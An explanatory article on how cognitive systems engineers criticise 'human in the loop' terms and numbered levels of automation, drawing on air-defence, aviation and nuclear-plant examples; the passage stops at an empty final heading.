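# The cognitive systems engineering critique of "human in the loop" and levels of automation

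## What do "in the loop" and "level of automation" mean?

"Human in the loop" describes an automated system that cannot take some important step, such as firing a missile, until a person approves it. Engineers, armed forces and regulators use this phrase, along with "on the loop" and "out of the loop", to describe how much control people keep over a machine. A level of automation also describes this, as a numbered rank on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic operation. "Level of autonomy" usually means the same thing.

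The terms "in the loop" and "level of automation" developed in work on aircraft, undersea robots and weapons, and have since spread to software. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, lists interaction design with people in or on the loop among the research needs of current AI systems. Some of the most persistent critics of these terms work in cognitive systems engineering, the study and design of people and machines that together perform mental work such as monitoring, diagnosis and planning.

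### The control loop and supervisory control

The loop in these phrases is an engineering control loop. A controller senses the state of something, compares it with the intended state, decides on a correction, acts, and then senses again to check the result. A thermostat runs such a loop to control the temperature of a room, and a pilot runs one to fly an aircraft. Cummings, in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), describes how student pilots spend most of their training learning to scan the instruments so that they can immediately spot and correct any difference between what the aircraft is doing and what it should be doing. An autopilot runs the same loop with sensors and a computer, and can hold an aircraft steady for far longer than a pilot can.

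Once the autopilot is on, the pilot's job is to choose a heading and an altitude, watch, and take over if something looks wrong. This is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and intervenes when needed. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years, points out in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a supervisor does not control the system directly, but gets status reports from an intermediary, typically a computer. So the computer runs a fast inner loop of small corrections, while the person runs a slower outer loop of goals and interventions. Most of what the person knows about the inner loop comes from the display.

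An experimental robot arm from the late 1970s illustrates the arrangement. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted machines to do underwater jobs that put divers at risk, and their test system, SUPERMAN, let an operator teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and used other buttons to add instructions to grip, make a half turn and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt and the program repeated the turn. Otherwise, the arm put the nut in a box. After teaching the sequence, the operator could run it with one button and interrupt it at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing "stop". The same researchers distinguished *sharing* control, where person and computer work on a task at the same time, from *trading* it, where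 one hands the task to the other.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop terms describe what a person has to do, or can do, before a machine acts. For example, the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can be switched between two of the categories. In both settings, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it. The settings differ in the step from classification to launch.

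In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire unless an operator authorises the engagement. The operator is **in the loop**, which means the system acts only if a person approves.

A person is **on the loop** when a system acts unless that person stops it. In automatic mode, for example, the Patriot missile system will fire unless an operator halts the engagement.

In the third category, the same battery is in automatic mode, but the target is so fast that the missile launches before anyone could read the screen and react. The operator is **out of the loop** because no one can intervene in time. The only difference from the second case is the time available, since the switch is in the same position and the halt button still works.

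Armies have a practical reason to move along this sequence. Hawley explains that shooting down a ballistic missile involves steps too complex and too brief for people to take part in directly, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War of the early 1990s.

Writers use the terms differently. Hawley uses "on the loop" as another name for supervisory control in general, and reserves "autonomy" for systems that run without human guidance and leave people no ability to intervene. Cowen and Williams, in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021), a paper for a NATO-affiliated centre on air power, say that a person in the loop has complete control to start or stop the automation, while a person on the loop controls only its planning. An operator who can halt an automatic Patriot engagement is therefore on the loop by Hawley's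 definition but arguably still in the loop by theirs. Two officials could agree that a weapon must keep a human on the loop and have different weapons in mind. The definition based on approval and veto is the most common in debates about weapons, and the easiest to check against a real machine.

### The ten-level scale

Three loop terms are too few to distinguish all the ways of dividing work between a person and a machine. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review from the MIT group of remotely operated undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a finer scale with ten levels. The table paraphrases the levels in the form that later authors adopted and adds the loop term that best fits each one.

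| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
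| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

The steps between levels change different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows a choice that a person then makes. If the operator does nothing, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Patriot's switch moves the system roughly between these two levels. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out.

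Levels 6 and 7 match the loop terms only loosely. Level 6 keeps a person on the loop only if the time for a veto is long enough to use. Cummings puts the lag between nerve and muscle alone at about half a second, before any time for reading or thinking, so an operator with only half a second to veto would effectively be out of the loop. Conversely, a person at level 7 who hears of an action at once may still be able to stop it if it takes a while to complete, much as a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight.

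Engineers already had a cruder tool for dividing work between people and machines. In 1951 a US National Research Council committee preparing for a national air traffic control system listed what each does better: machines are fast and consistent, for example, and people cope better with variation. The list helped designers decide which jobs to hand over, while the levels described how much of a single decision to hand over. Cummings reads the levels as dealing mainly with authority, meaning who makes the final decision, and much less with how person and computer might work together.

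Cummings also says the scale caught on because most engineers and computer scientists have little training in how people interact with complex systems and look for clear, preferably quantitative, design criteria. The levels helped them picture the available designs and gave them a language for debating rival design philosophies. She calls the scale imperfect and says nobody intended it as a rigid set of design criteria. Others proposed their own scales, including a five-level one by the engineer Mica Endsley that included artificial intelligence.

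### Rating four stages separately

A single number poorly describes the automation of a machine that gathers all the information but makes none of the decisions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead split a task into four stages and rated the automation of each from low to high. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. They follow a simplified model of how a person handles information, and they also resemble one turn of the control loop. Sheridan had also co-written the original scale that this model revised.

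Patriot shows why it is useful to rate each stage separately, as the revision does. Automation at the first stage is high in both modes because the radar gathers the information. At the second stage, automation is moderate because the computer classifies what the radar has found, while people contribute outside information and context. The modes differ at the third stage, where semi-automatic mode is near level 5 of the old scale and automatic mode is near level 6. Automation at the fourth stage is high again because the missile steers itself to the target. Calling the whole system "a level 6" would therefore describe only the third stage.

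| Stage | Patriot, semi-automatic mode | Patriot, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: radar detects objects | High: the same |
| Analysing it | Middle: computer classifies, people add context | Middle: the same |
| Choosing | Fires only if an operator approves | Fires unless an operator objects |
| Acting | High: missile guides itself | High: the same |

Parasuraman and his co-authors also advised designers using the model on how to choose a level. Designers should first ask how a given kind and degree of automation will affect the performance of the people who work with it, then consider factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They urged care because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Critics of levels make the same point in nearly the same words. The two sides disagree about whether a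 scale, even one applied four times, can help a designer anticipate those changes.

### Cognitive systems engineering

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down while its operators struggled to work out what was wrong. Woods and Hollnagel call this a "fundamental surprise" in *Anomaly Response*. The accident prompted an international effort to re-examine how teams of operators handle such emergencies, and engineers began to redesign control rooms around digital displays, hoping to support operators better.

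David Woods, an American psychologist, joined the research centre of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse that same year and worked on control-room displays. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, was studying records of reactor operators' performance with colleagues at the Risø laboratory in Denmark. As Sanderson recounts in *Understanding Cognitive Work* (2017), the Risø team needed one framework to interpret its event reports, interviews and simulator recordings, and meant it to be a practical tool for engineers.

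Researchers had to watch people at work because asking them was not enough. Woods and Hollnagel's *Discovering Patterns in Joint Cognitive Systems at Work* describes a team that observed nuclear operators dealing with simulated faults in the year after the accident. Several times the observers saw one operator move to the reactor displays and could not tell how he had known to check them. When they asked what had prompted the move, the operators gave only vague, general answers.

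Hollnagel and Woods named the new field and set out its programme in *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999), a journal reprint of their 1983 paper. They contrasted their approach with traditional studies of people and machines, which worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. The field's name has caused some confusion, and Hollnagel, quoted in *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017), distinguishes two readings of it, systems engineering from a cognitive point of view and the engineering of cognitive systems. He and Woods meant the second. They proposed to engineer the joint cognitive system, which is the people and machines that carry out a task together, treated as one unit of analysis.

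The field shares some of its roots with the levels of automation, and the critics and the researchers who devised the scale read each other's work from the start. Sanderson traces the field's principles partly to European research on people and machines in the decade before Three Mile Island, and one of the works she cites for that research is a 1976 volume that Sheridan co-edited.

Others soon joined the two founders. Nadine Sarter worked with Woods on airline cockpits, and Sidney Dekker wrote about accidents and what investigators mean by human error. Gary Klein studied how experienced people decide under pressure, while Robert Hoffman studied expertise. Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matthew Johnson came to the subject from designing robots and software that work in teams with people. These researchers do not agree on everything, but they share a critique of "human in the loop" and levels of automation.

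Cognitive systems engineers argue that operator and machine succeed or fail as one system, so a label that gives only the machine's level of automation or the person's place in the loop leaves out much of what determines the outcome. Automation changes human work rather than removing it, and the work left for people can be harder than what they did before. Loops and levels describe who has the authority to act, but they hide failures of coordination and the sudden failures that occur when events go beyond what the system's designers anticipated.

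## Why treat the operator and the automation as one system?

Cognitive systems engineers think that how well a missile battery identifies aircraft depends on how its operators and identification software work together. They therefore expect that testing the operators and the software separately on the same recorded radar tracks, then combining the two scores, would predict little about the battery's performance.

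Suppose, for illustration, that every aircraft is either a friend or an enemy, the software mislabels 5 per cent of them, and an operator working alone mislabels 10 per cent. If the two never mislabel the same aircraft, the battery makes no errors when the crew settles every disagreement correctly, and mislabels 15 per cent when the crew settles every one wrongly. To narrow that range, the engineer has to find out how far the two sets of mistakes overlap and how crews settle disagreements. The engineer cannot learn either from tests of the software alone or the operator alone.

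### From separate parts to a joint cognitive system

Engineers can often predict what a machine will do from the properties of its parts. Hollnagel and Woods argued in 1983 that they cannot do this for a machine and its operator together. Operators act on a mental model of the machine, their idea of what it is doing and how it will respond. The machine embodies an image of the operator, which consists of its designers' assumptions about the person who will use it. If the model or the image is wrong, the combination can fail even when the operator and the machine each work as intended.

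The loss of Air France Flight 447, retold in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), shows how this can happen. In 2009 ice blocked the airliner's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot stopped flying the aircraft, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. A stall warning sounded, but the nose then rose so far that the computer rejected its readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose is the way out of a stall, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died.

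A test of the warning software alone would have shown it working as designed, and a test of pilots with a consistent warning would not have exposed them to this trap. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as software, on the condition that the pilot gets a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, which draws on investigations of how pilots use cockpit automation, suggests that such problems may be breakdowns in coordination rather than over-automation or human error.

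Hollnagel and Woods concluded that analysis should start from the whole system. They first defined a cognitive system as one that adapts, using knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. Their 2005 book, which Bade (2008) reviewed in *Cognitive systems*, put more weight on experience and on keeping order. Hollnagel also defines a cognitive system more simply as one that can control what it does. People, organisations and some machines fit this definition, so calling a machine "cognitive" does not imply that it thinks as a person does.

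Any combination of two or more systems is a joint cognitive system if at least one of them is a cognitive system. A gunner with a rangefinder is one, and so is an air-defence brigade. Hollnagel defines the joint system by what it does rather than by its parts.

The whole system can also do things that a list of each part's functions and skills would miss. Harris (2013), in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, describes a flight deck on which the weather radar shows a storm ahead. The first officer starts looking for a new route, and the captain sees this and realises, before the first officer has said anything, that the aircraft must change course.

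### Where the system ends

Harris, following Hollnagel, compares the boundaries of a joint system to the skins of an onion. An analyst can draw the boundary around one pilot and the controls, the flight deck, or the whole air transport system, depending on the question. In a missile battery, studying one operator and a console may be enough to explain why the operator misread a label. To explain why two batteries labelled the same aircraft differently, the analyst has to include both crews and the link between them.

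Researchers disagree about how widely the system's boundary can be drawn. *Design of joint systems* compares three approaches and finds that Hollnagel and Woods's focuses on the relation between people and technology, while the other two also include the environment in the system.

New technology can move the boundary too. In *Flight decks and free flight*, Hollnagel considered a plan to give pilots more freedom to choose routes, with less direction from air traffic controllers. He expected the plan to change the structure of the work, which would also change the boundaries of the joint systems and the demands of controlling them. He therefore wanted researchers to understand those changes before measuring the effect on pilots.

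This flexibility lets an analyst who dislikes a conclusion keep enlarging the system until the cause lies somewhere else. A claim about a joint system therefore means little until its author has stated both the question and the system's boundary.

### The Fitts list and the substitution myth

An established alternative to this approach is function allocation, in which designers break work into separate functions and assign each one to a person or a machine. The standard tool for this became the 1951 list of 11 statements about what people and machines each do better. The list is named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, although ten researchers wrote the report that contained it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that the list's nickname, MABA-MABA, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".

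Later researchers made the method more flexible. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes schemes in which software shifts tasks between people and machines as circumstances change. These schemes still treat a task as unchanged when it passes from one to the other.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject that assumption, along with the list and attempts to refine it. They argue that allocation is a quantitative exercise in "who does what", while the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

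Bradshaw and colleagues explain that automating a subtask redistributes the work and creates new dependencies between the people and machines doing it. For example, a household robot may do many things on its own, but its owner now has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it. The **substitution myth** is the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the work.

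*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* defends the list, arguing that it meets six important criteria for judging scientific theories, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) agrees that the strengths and limits of people and machines still matter to design, but criticizes the list for treating them as fixed, when what each can contribute depends on the situation.

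That paper cites a study of scheduling for military transport, a job that looks well suited to a computer. The software's schedules were usually obsolete because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. When planners could adjust the software's parameters and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone. A designer who asked whether people or machines are better at scheduling would not have arrived at that arrangement.

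Designers can still use the list to rule out poor assignments, such as asking a person to compare thousands of radar returns a second, but it does not identify the work that a good assignment creates.

### Automating target identification

An operator in an air-defence crew who identifies aircraft by hand looks at each aircraft's speed, height and heading, checks whether it answers an electronic query with the right code, compares it with known flight plans, perhaps calls a neighbouring unit, and then labels it friendly, hostile or unknown. If an engineer automates this identification step, the choice is sensible by the logic of the Fitts list, since software is fast and consistent, and the operator appears to have one job fewer.

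In practice, the crew and the people who support it have at least four new ones.

| New job | What people now have to do | What they depend on to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Load current codes and flight corridors; choose how strong the evidence must be before the software labels an aircraft hostile | Up-to-date orders, and a clear account of what each setting does |
| Monitoring | Watch whether the labels make sense and whether the radar and data links behind them still work | A display that gives the reasons for a label |
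| Cross-checking | Compare doubtful labels with other evidence | Knowledge of what evidence the software has already used, and time to look for more |
| Recovering | Stop an engagement, correct the label, warn other units that received it, and identify aircraft by hand if the software fails | A working way to hold fire, and recent practice at the old job |

These jobs affect one another. If the crew sets a strict standard for "hostile", the software will label more aircraft "unknown", and the operator will have more cross-checking to do when the sky is busiest. If the operator checks a label against the same radar track that the software used, a match adds almost no new evidence, although it may feel like confirmation. Once the software shares its labels automatically, recovering from one error can involve several units.

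Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, describe the same pattern across military automation. Operators take on the extra work of monitoring the technology and coordinating with it, and have to train to a high standard, although buyers may expect automation to need fewer people and less training. Skill loss and lapses of vigilance can add to the burden. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them.

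The engineer's original 10 per cent error rate for the operator is also out of date, because it came from someone who identified every aircraft by hand, whereas the battery's operator now mostly reviews labels. Automation may still be the right decision, particularly against targets too fast for manual identification. The only way to find out how much it improves identification is to test the crew and the software together, with the crew doing its new jobs.

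### Dividing a system in order to build it

A practical objection to the joint view is that somebody has to divide the system, because one contractor writes the software, another builds the display and the army trains the crew. Harris, who favours the joint view, sees "almost a fundamental contradiction" between holistic analysis and the designers' need to break large components into smaller ones and specify formally how they interact. He recommends that designers first describe the whole system, including its boundaries, objectives, possible states and the role of the people in it.

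In *A framework for describing interaction*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) accept that performance makes sense only at the level of the joint system, but argue that analysts can still locate the "joints" where person and machine meet. Their method marks three kinds of point on a timeline: perception points, where the operator can receive information; decision points, where the operator can decide what to do; and action points, where the operator can affect the process.

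In the identification example, the perception point comes when a label appears on the screen, and the last action point is the last moment the operator can stop the engagement. If a designer speeds up the launch sequence without speeding up the display, the time between these points shrinks. Both components may still meet their specifications, but the operator no longer has time to decide. A designer who drew a timeline would see the problem before anyone built the system.

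Lundberg and Johansson illustrate the method with an episode from a simulated air traffic control tower and a procedure from a design for managing drone traffic. These cases show that analysts can describe the joints, but not that systems designed this way perform better. Coactive design, a method that Johnson, Bradshaw and others developed, also starts from the dependencies between people and machines. Some practitioners have adopted the joint view too. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has published guidance on it, *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024).

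The objection therefore refutes any claim that a joint system is indivisible, but not the narrower claim that engineers must specify the connections as carefully as the parts and then test the whole system.

### Who answers for what a joint system does?

A moral objection is harder to answer. If the operator and the automation acted as one system, a commander or manufacturer could say that "the system" killed someone, and no person would be held responsible.

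In the accidents Elish studied, people often blamed the wrong person. She coined the term **moral crumple zone** for cases in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Three Mile Island is one of her main examples. Operators there shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, and nothing showed that valves on a backup supply had been shut since a test two days earlier. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it mainly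 on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at a phone, so she may have been partly to blame. But Elish argues that public attention shifted to her and away from the people who had designed her job and disabled the automatic braking.

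The habit is much older than computers. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, recall that in 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose observations did not match his own. The astronomer Bessel later studied the case and found systematic factors behind the imprecise observations.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their mostly American press coverage, so it shows that moral crumple zones occur but not how common they are.

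Bradshaw and colleagues address the worry that nobody will be held responsible if the operator and the automation are treated as one system. They write that only people can bear responsibility for consequences, and only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. On this view, the joint system is used to explain performance, not to assign blame. An investigator can study the operator and software together, then ask who chose the settings, who approved the display and who decided how much training the crew would get.

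This meets the objection in principle, because every delegation of authority can be traced to a person, but it does not determine how to divide responsibility among the people involved. Aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, but Elish objects that "while control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly". Spreading responsibility more widely has its own risk, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a failure, it is hard to hold any one of them to account.

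Before fielding a weapon, an armed force can reduce both risks by naming who is responsible for setting up, monitoring, cross-checking and recovering. Those assignments are fair only if each person has the information, time and authority to do the job. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but, in Elish's account, had too little information or authority to fix it.

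## What is wrong with ranking machines by level of autonomy?

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommends that the US Department of Defense (DoD) replace levels of autonomy with a framework that makes designers decide explicitly how people and computers will share each function. The department had asked the panel of advisers behind the report to find ways to use automation more aggressively, and the panel concluded that the armed forces made too little use of proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing. But after reviewing many department-funded studies of levels, the panel judged them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

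The Defense Science Board thought developers had misunderstood Sheridan's scale. It read the scale as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are working together at a given moment, but developers had treated it as a roadmap on which each level was a harder technical milestone than the one before. The armed services, and even groups within a single service, also spent time and money on competing definitions of autonomy.

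### One mission at several levels

A mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time, and people and computers can divide the work differently for each one. A single system can therefore be at several levels at once. In the following example of an imaginary armed drone, each function is rated at the nearest level of the ten-level scale.

| Function | How the drone and its crew share it | Level |
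|---|---|---|
| Flying between set points | The drone flies the route and reports its position | 7 |
| Avoiding a storm | Software offers three new routes and the crew picks one | 3 |
| Releasing a weapon | The crew decides and acts | 1 |
| Returning home after losing its radio link | The drone decides and acts, and the crew cannot reach it | 10 |

The average is just over 5, the level at which a computer acts if a person approves, but none of the drone's functions works that way. Rating the drone by its highest level would make it look like a weapon nobody can control, and rating it by its lowest would make it look like a remote-controlled aircraft. A buyer who asked for "a level 5 drone" would not be specifying which functions should be automated or how much.

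The four-stage model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 partly meets this objection by allowing different ratings for different parts of a task. But four functions with four stages each need 16 ratings, and if the ratings also change between the start, middle and end of the mission, the drone needs up to 48. That many ratings would describe the drone much better, but they would no longer rank it against other drones. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, see a similar risk in multiplying hierarchies. Researchers could end up describing unique arrangements one by one, without the general predictions that made levels attractive to designers.

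### How a roadmap can produce a brittle machine

Suppose the drone's developers have a contract to raise route planning from level 3 to level 6, so that the software picks a route itself and follows it unless the crew objects. They can meet that milestone by improving the software until it picks good routes in every situation they have modelled. The milestone does not require a display that explains the choice or a quick way for the crew to change half of a route when the weather worsens, and in ordinary conditions nobody will notice that these are missing.

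The Defense Science Board argued that designs of this kind are brittle, meaning that their performance collapses suddenly outside the situations they handle well. A planning algorithm is optimal only for conditions its designers understood and modelled. In other conditions, people have to fill the gaps, so the armed forces need more staff than they expected. The Board also linked brittle designs to friendly-fire deaths.

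Engineers tend to treat the numbers as targets. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings said that her engineering students take levels literally and, when told there is a level five, think "I'm going to design to level five". She added that specialists know a mission involves several levels, but most people do not.

It is harder to tell how much of the brittleness came from levels. The Defense Science Board also reported that the armed forces had rushed many drones into war without adequate training, support or plans for using them, which would produce some of the same problems. The Board did not reach its conclusions independently of the critics in cognitive systems engineering, since it cited Woods and Hollnagel on brittle designs and described autonomous systems as joint cognitive systems. The objection that one machine occupies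 several levels does not depend on this history, because anyone can check it against a real system.

The Board also argued, less convincingly, that levels feed commanders' fears of machines acting without limits, when in fact people supervise every system to some degree. The claim about supervision is true only if "supervise" includes setting limits in advance. When a missile launches before its operator can react, the operator can supervise the launch only by setting limits beforehand, and a commander has good reason to ask about it.

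### What a machine can do and what it may do

The following year, Bradshaw and three colleagues, including Woods, welcomed the Board's report and listed seven beliefs about autonomy that they called "deadly myths". Their list extends the case against levels to the general idea of an autonomous machine.

| Myth | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Autonomy is a single quantity | It has at least two dimensions |
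| Levels of autonomy are a scientific basis for roadmaps | A mission's functions overlap and change, and each can have its own division of work |
| Autonomy is a component that engineers can add | It describes how a machine, its work and its situation interact |
| "Autonomous systems" are autonomous | No machine or person copes with every task and situation |
| Full autonomy removes the need to work with people | The hardest deployments, such as disaster-inspection robots, have relied on human experts |
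| Machines simply replace or multiply human ability | Automation changes the work that people do |
| Full autonomy is possible and always desirable | It is barely possible, and organisations use gains in efficiency to demand more or faster work |

The two dimensions in the first row are **self-sufficiency**, which is what a machine can do alone, and **self-directedness**, which is what people allow it to do alone. When people casually call a machine "autonomous," they may mean either one.

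NASA's early Mars rovers were able to do more by themselves than they were allowed to. A mistake would have been so serious that a large team of engineers controlled them closely. A household thermostat installed outdoors in Antarctica would have more freedom than its abilities justified. It would switch the heating on and off without human approval, in a climate far colder than its designers had in mind.

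Ranking the two machines requires deciding how much each dimension counts. Suppose the rover scores 8 out of 10 for self-sufficiency and 2 for self-directedness, while the thermostat scores 3 and 9. If both dimensions count equally, the rover averages 5 and the thermostat 6, so the thermostat ranks as more autonomous. If self-sufficiency counts double, the rover averages 6 and the thermostat 5. These scores are invented, but the order depends on the weights whenever one machine is ahead on one dimension and behind on the other.

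Moving a thermostat into a heated house would make it more self-sufficient without changing the machine. An autonomy rating therefore has to specify the situation as well as the machine.

Bradshaw and colleagues use the two dimensions to identify different mistakes. People rely too little on a capable machine when they restrict what it may do, as NASA did, and they trust a machine too much when they let it act freely in situations it cannot handle. A machine that scores low on both dimensions is a burden to its operators. Even one that scores high on both can cause trouble if the people working with it cannot tell what it is doing.

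The ten-level scale deals mainly with authority, so it mostly measures self-directedness. Moving a machine from level 5 to level 6 gives it more authority without making it more capable. A developer who treats that move as technical progress could give a machine more freedom than it can handle.

This also suggests that the scale works better for recording how much authority a machine has over one decision in one situation, where the two-dimensional objection has little force. Bradshaw and colleagues doubt that the levels always form a consistent order even then, and a constructed example supports them. Software that cuts a thousand possible targets to one and waits for approval is at level 5, while software that dims a screen at night and reports afterwards is at level 7, even though the screen software leaves people far more of the important thinking.

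Critics also complain that levels of autonomy give designers too little guidance and do not put people at the centre. The same would be true of almost any classification, so this counts against levels mainly when someone uses them as a design method, as the US armed services had done.

Shneiderman (2020) objects to a different assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. He rates the two separately and urges designers to aim for a high level of both. In a car with anti-lock brakes, for example, the computer releases and reapplies the brakes faster than a driver could, which helps the driver keep steering during a hard stop. This combination of high automation and high human control has no obvious place on a single scale from human control to computer control.

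### Why airlines dropped rigid levels

In 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a US aviation group, reported on how pilots use the systems that manage an aircraft's flight path. In a passage that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, the group found that several airlines had started with policies that defined levels of automation as a rigid hierarchy. After using these definitions in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed.

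Pilots can select a cockpit's automated features separately. The autopilot steers the aircraft, the autothrottle controls engine thrust, the flight director displays the steering needed to follow a path, and the flight management system holds the programmed route. If each of the four is simply on or off, there are 16 possible combinations, but a scale that adds one feature at a time has only five steps, from none to all four, and leaves out the other 11. If one pilot steers by hand and leaves thrust to the autothrottle, while another sets thrust by hand and leaves steering to the autopilot, neither is clearly using a higher level of automation.

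The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Abbott, a human-factors scientist at the US Federal Aviation Administration who co-wrote the 2013 report, adds in *Some lessons learned about pilots and flight deck automated systems* that they kept only the top level, with everything on, and the bottom level, with everything off. She still considers levels useful for communicating ideas about automation. She advises airlines to replace their automation policies with policies on managing the flight path that make clear that pilots are always responsible for the path and that automated systems are among their tools.

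Neither account gives the number of airlines or shows that flying became safer after the change. Abbott's article draws on the working group's findings, so it does not independently confirm them. Still, these airlines had chosen levels and trained pilots to use them, so their change of mind is stronger evidence than a critic's prediction.

Jamieson and Skraaning report a similar response from the oil industry. A technical group on automated drilling had considered levels of automation over five or six meetings. When a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody said yes. This is only one anecdote, but it involves people who were trying to build automated systems.

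### The case for keeping levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the dispute over levels of automation. David Kaber, an engineer who had devised a set of levels with Mica Endsley, wrote the lead article, and other researchers replied. According to EE World Online, Kaber acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels do not show who is responsible for what a system does.

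Kaber wanted to improve levels of automation instead of abandoning them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he called for levels that describe how people respond to each division of work, in both normal and abnormal conditions. A designer could then see the likely effects on performance, workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

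He also sees a limited use for levels. Designers would use them early on to list feasible ways of dividing the work and estimate the results. They would then use other methods, including coactive design, to work out how people and machines will coordinate. In the drone example, a team might start by comparing software that recommends a route with software that follows one unless the crew objects. The team would still have to design the display and a way to change the route.

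Endsley's position is similar. According to Kaber's summary of her 2018 reply, levels are useful but designers need a model that covers more factors. Her model treats the level as one variable alongside the interface and the way people and automation interact. Wickens, who co-wrote the four-stage model, also defends the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

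These defences are persuasive on one point, since a team building a route planner has to decide whether the software needs the crew's approval, whatever the team calls that decision. Even the Board's own framework requires designers to allocate functions between people and computers. Critics can reasonably say that the decision about approval is only one of many, but Endsley and Kaber agree with that.

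A larger disagreement is about whether knowing the level of automation helps an engineer predict how people will perform, as it should if levels are to guide design. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it does in complex work, partly because most of the experiments used students on laboratory tasks. Kaber hoped that finer levels would predict better, but Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concept itself was faulty, in which case more detail would not help. They also rejected his argument that researchers should keep levels until they have a replacement, since the lack of an alternative does not make poor predictions safer to use.

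Their experience designing control rooms for highly automated nuclear plants had raised questions that levels of automation did not address. Should operators deal with many separate automated systems, or with one that represents them all? Should one crew member handle those exchanges, or the whole crew? Two control rooms could have the same level of automation for every function and still differ in both respects.

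Sheridan's reply was more sceptical. In a passage quoted by EE World Online, he wrote that turning the allocation of functions into a science "may be an unachievable objective", and he expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. He had already organised a debate in 1997 about whether designers could ever divide such work rationally, which Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998) summarised in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*. Woods, the critic of levels, was on the side arguing that designers could.

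Sheridan's doubt weakens the case for using levels to make predictions, but it also applies to the alternatives. If no method can reliably predict how people will work with a new machine, designers who replace levels with a more detailed framework will still have to build prototypes and watch people use them.

### Levels on the road

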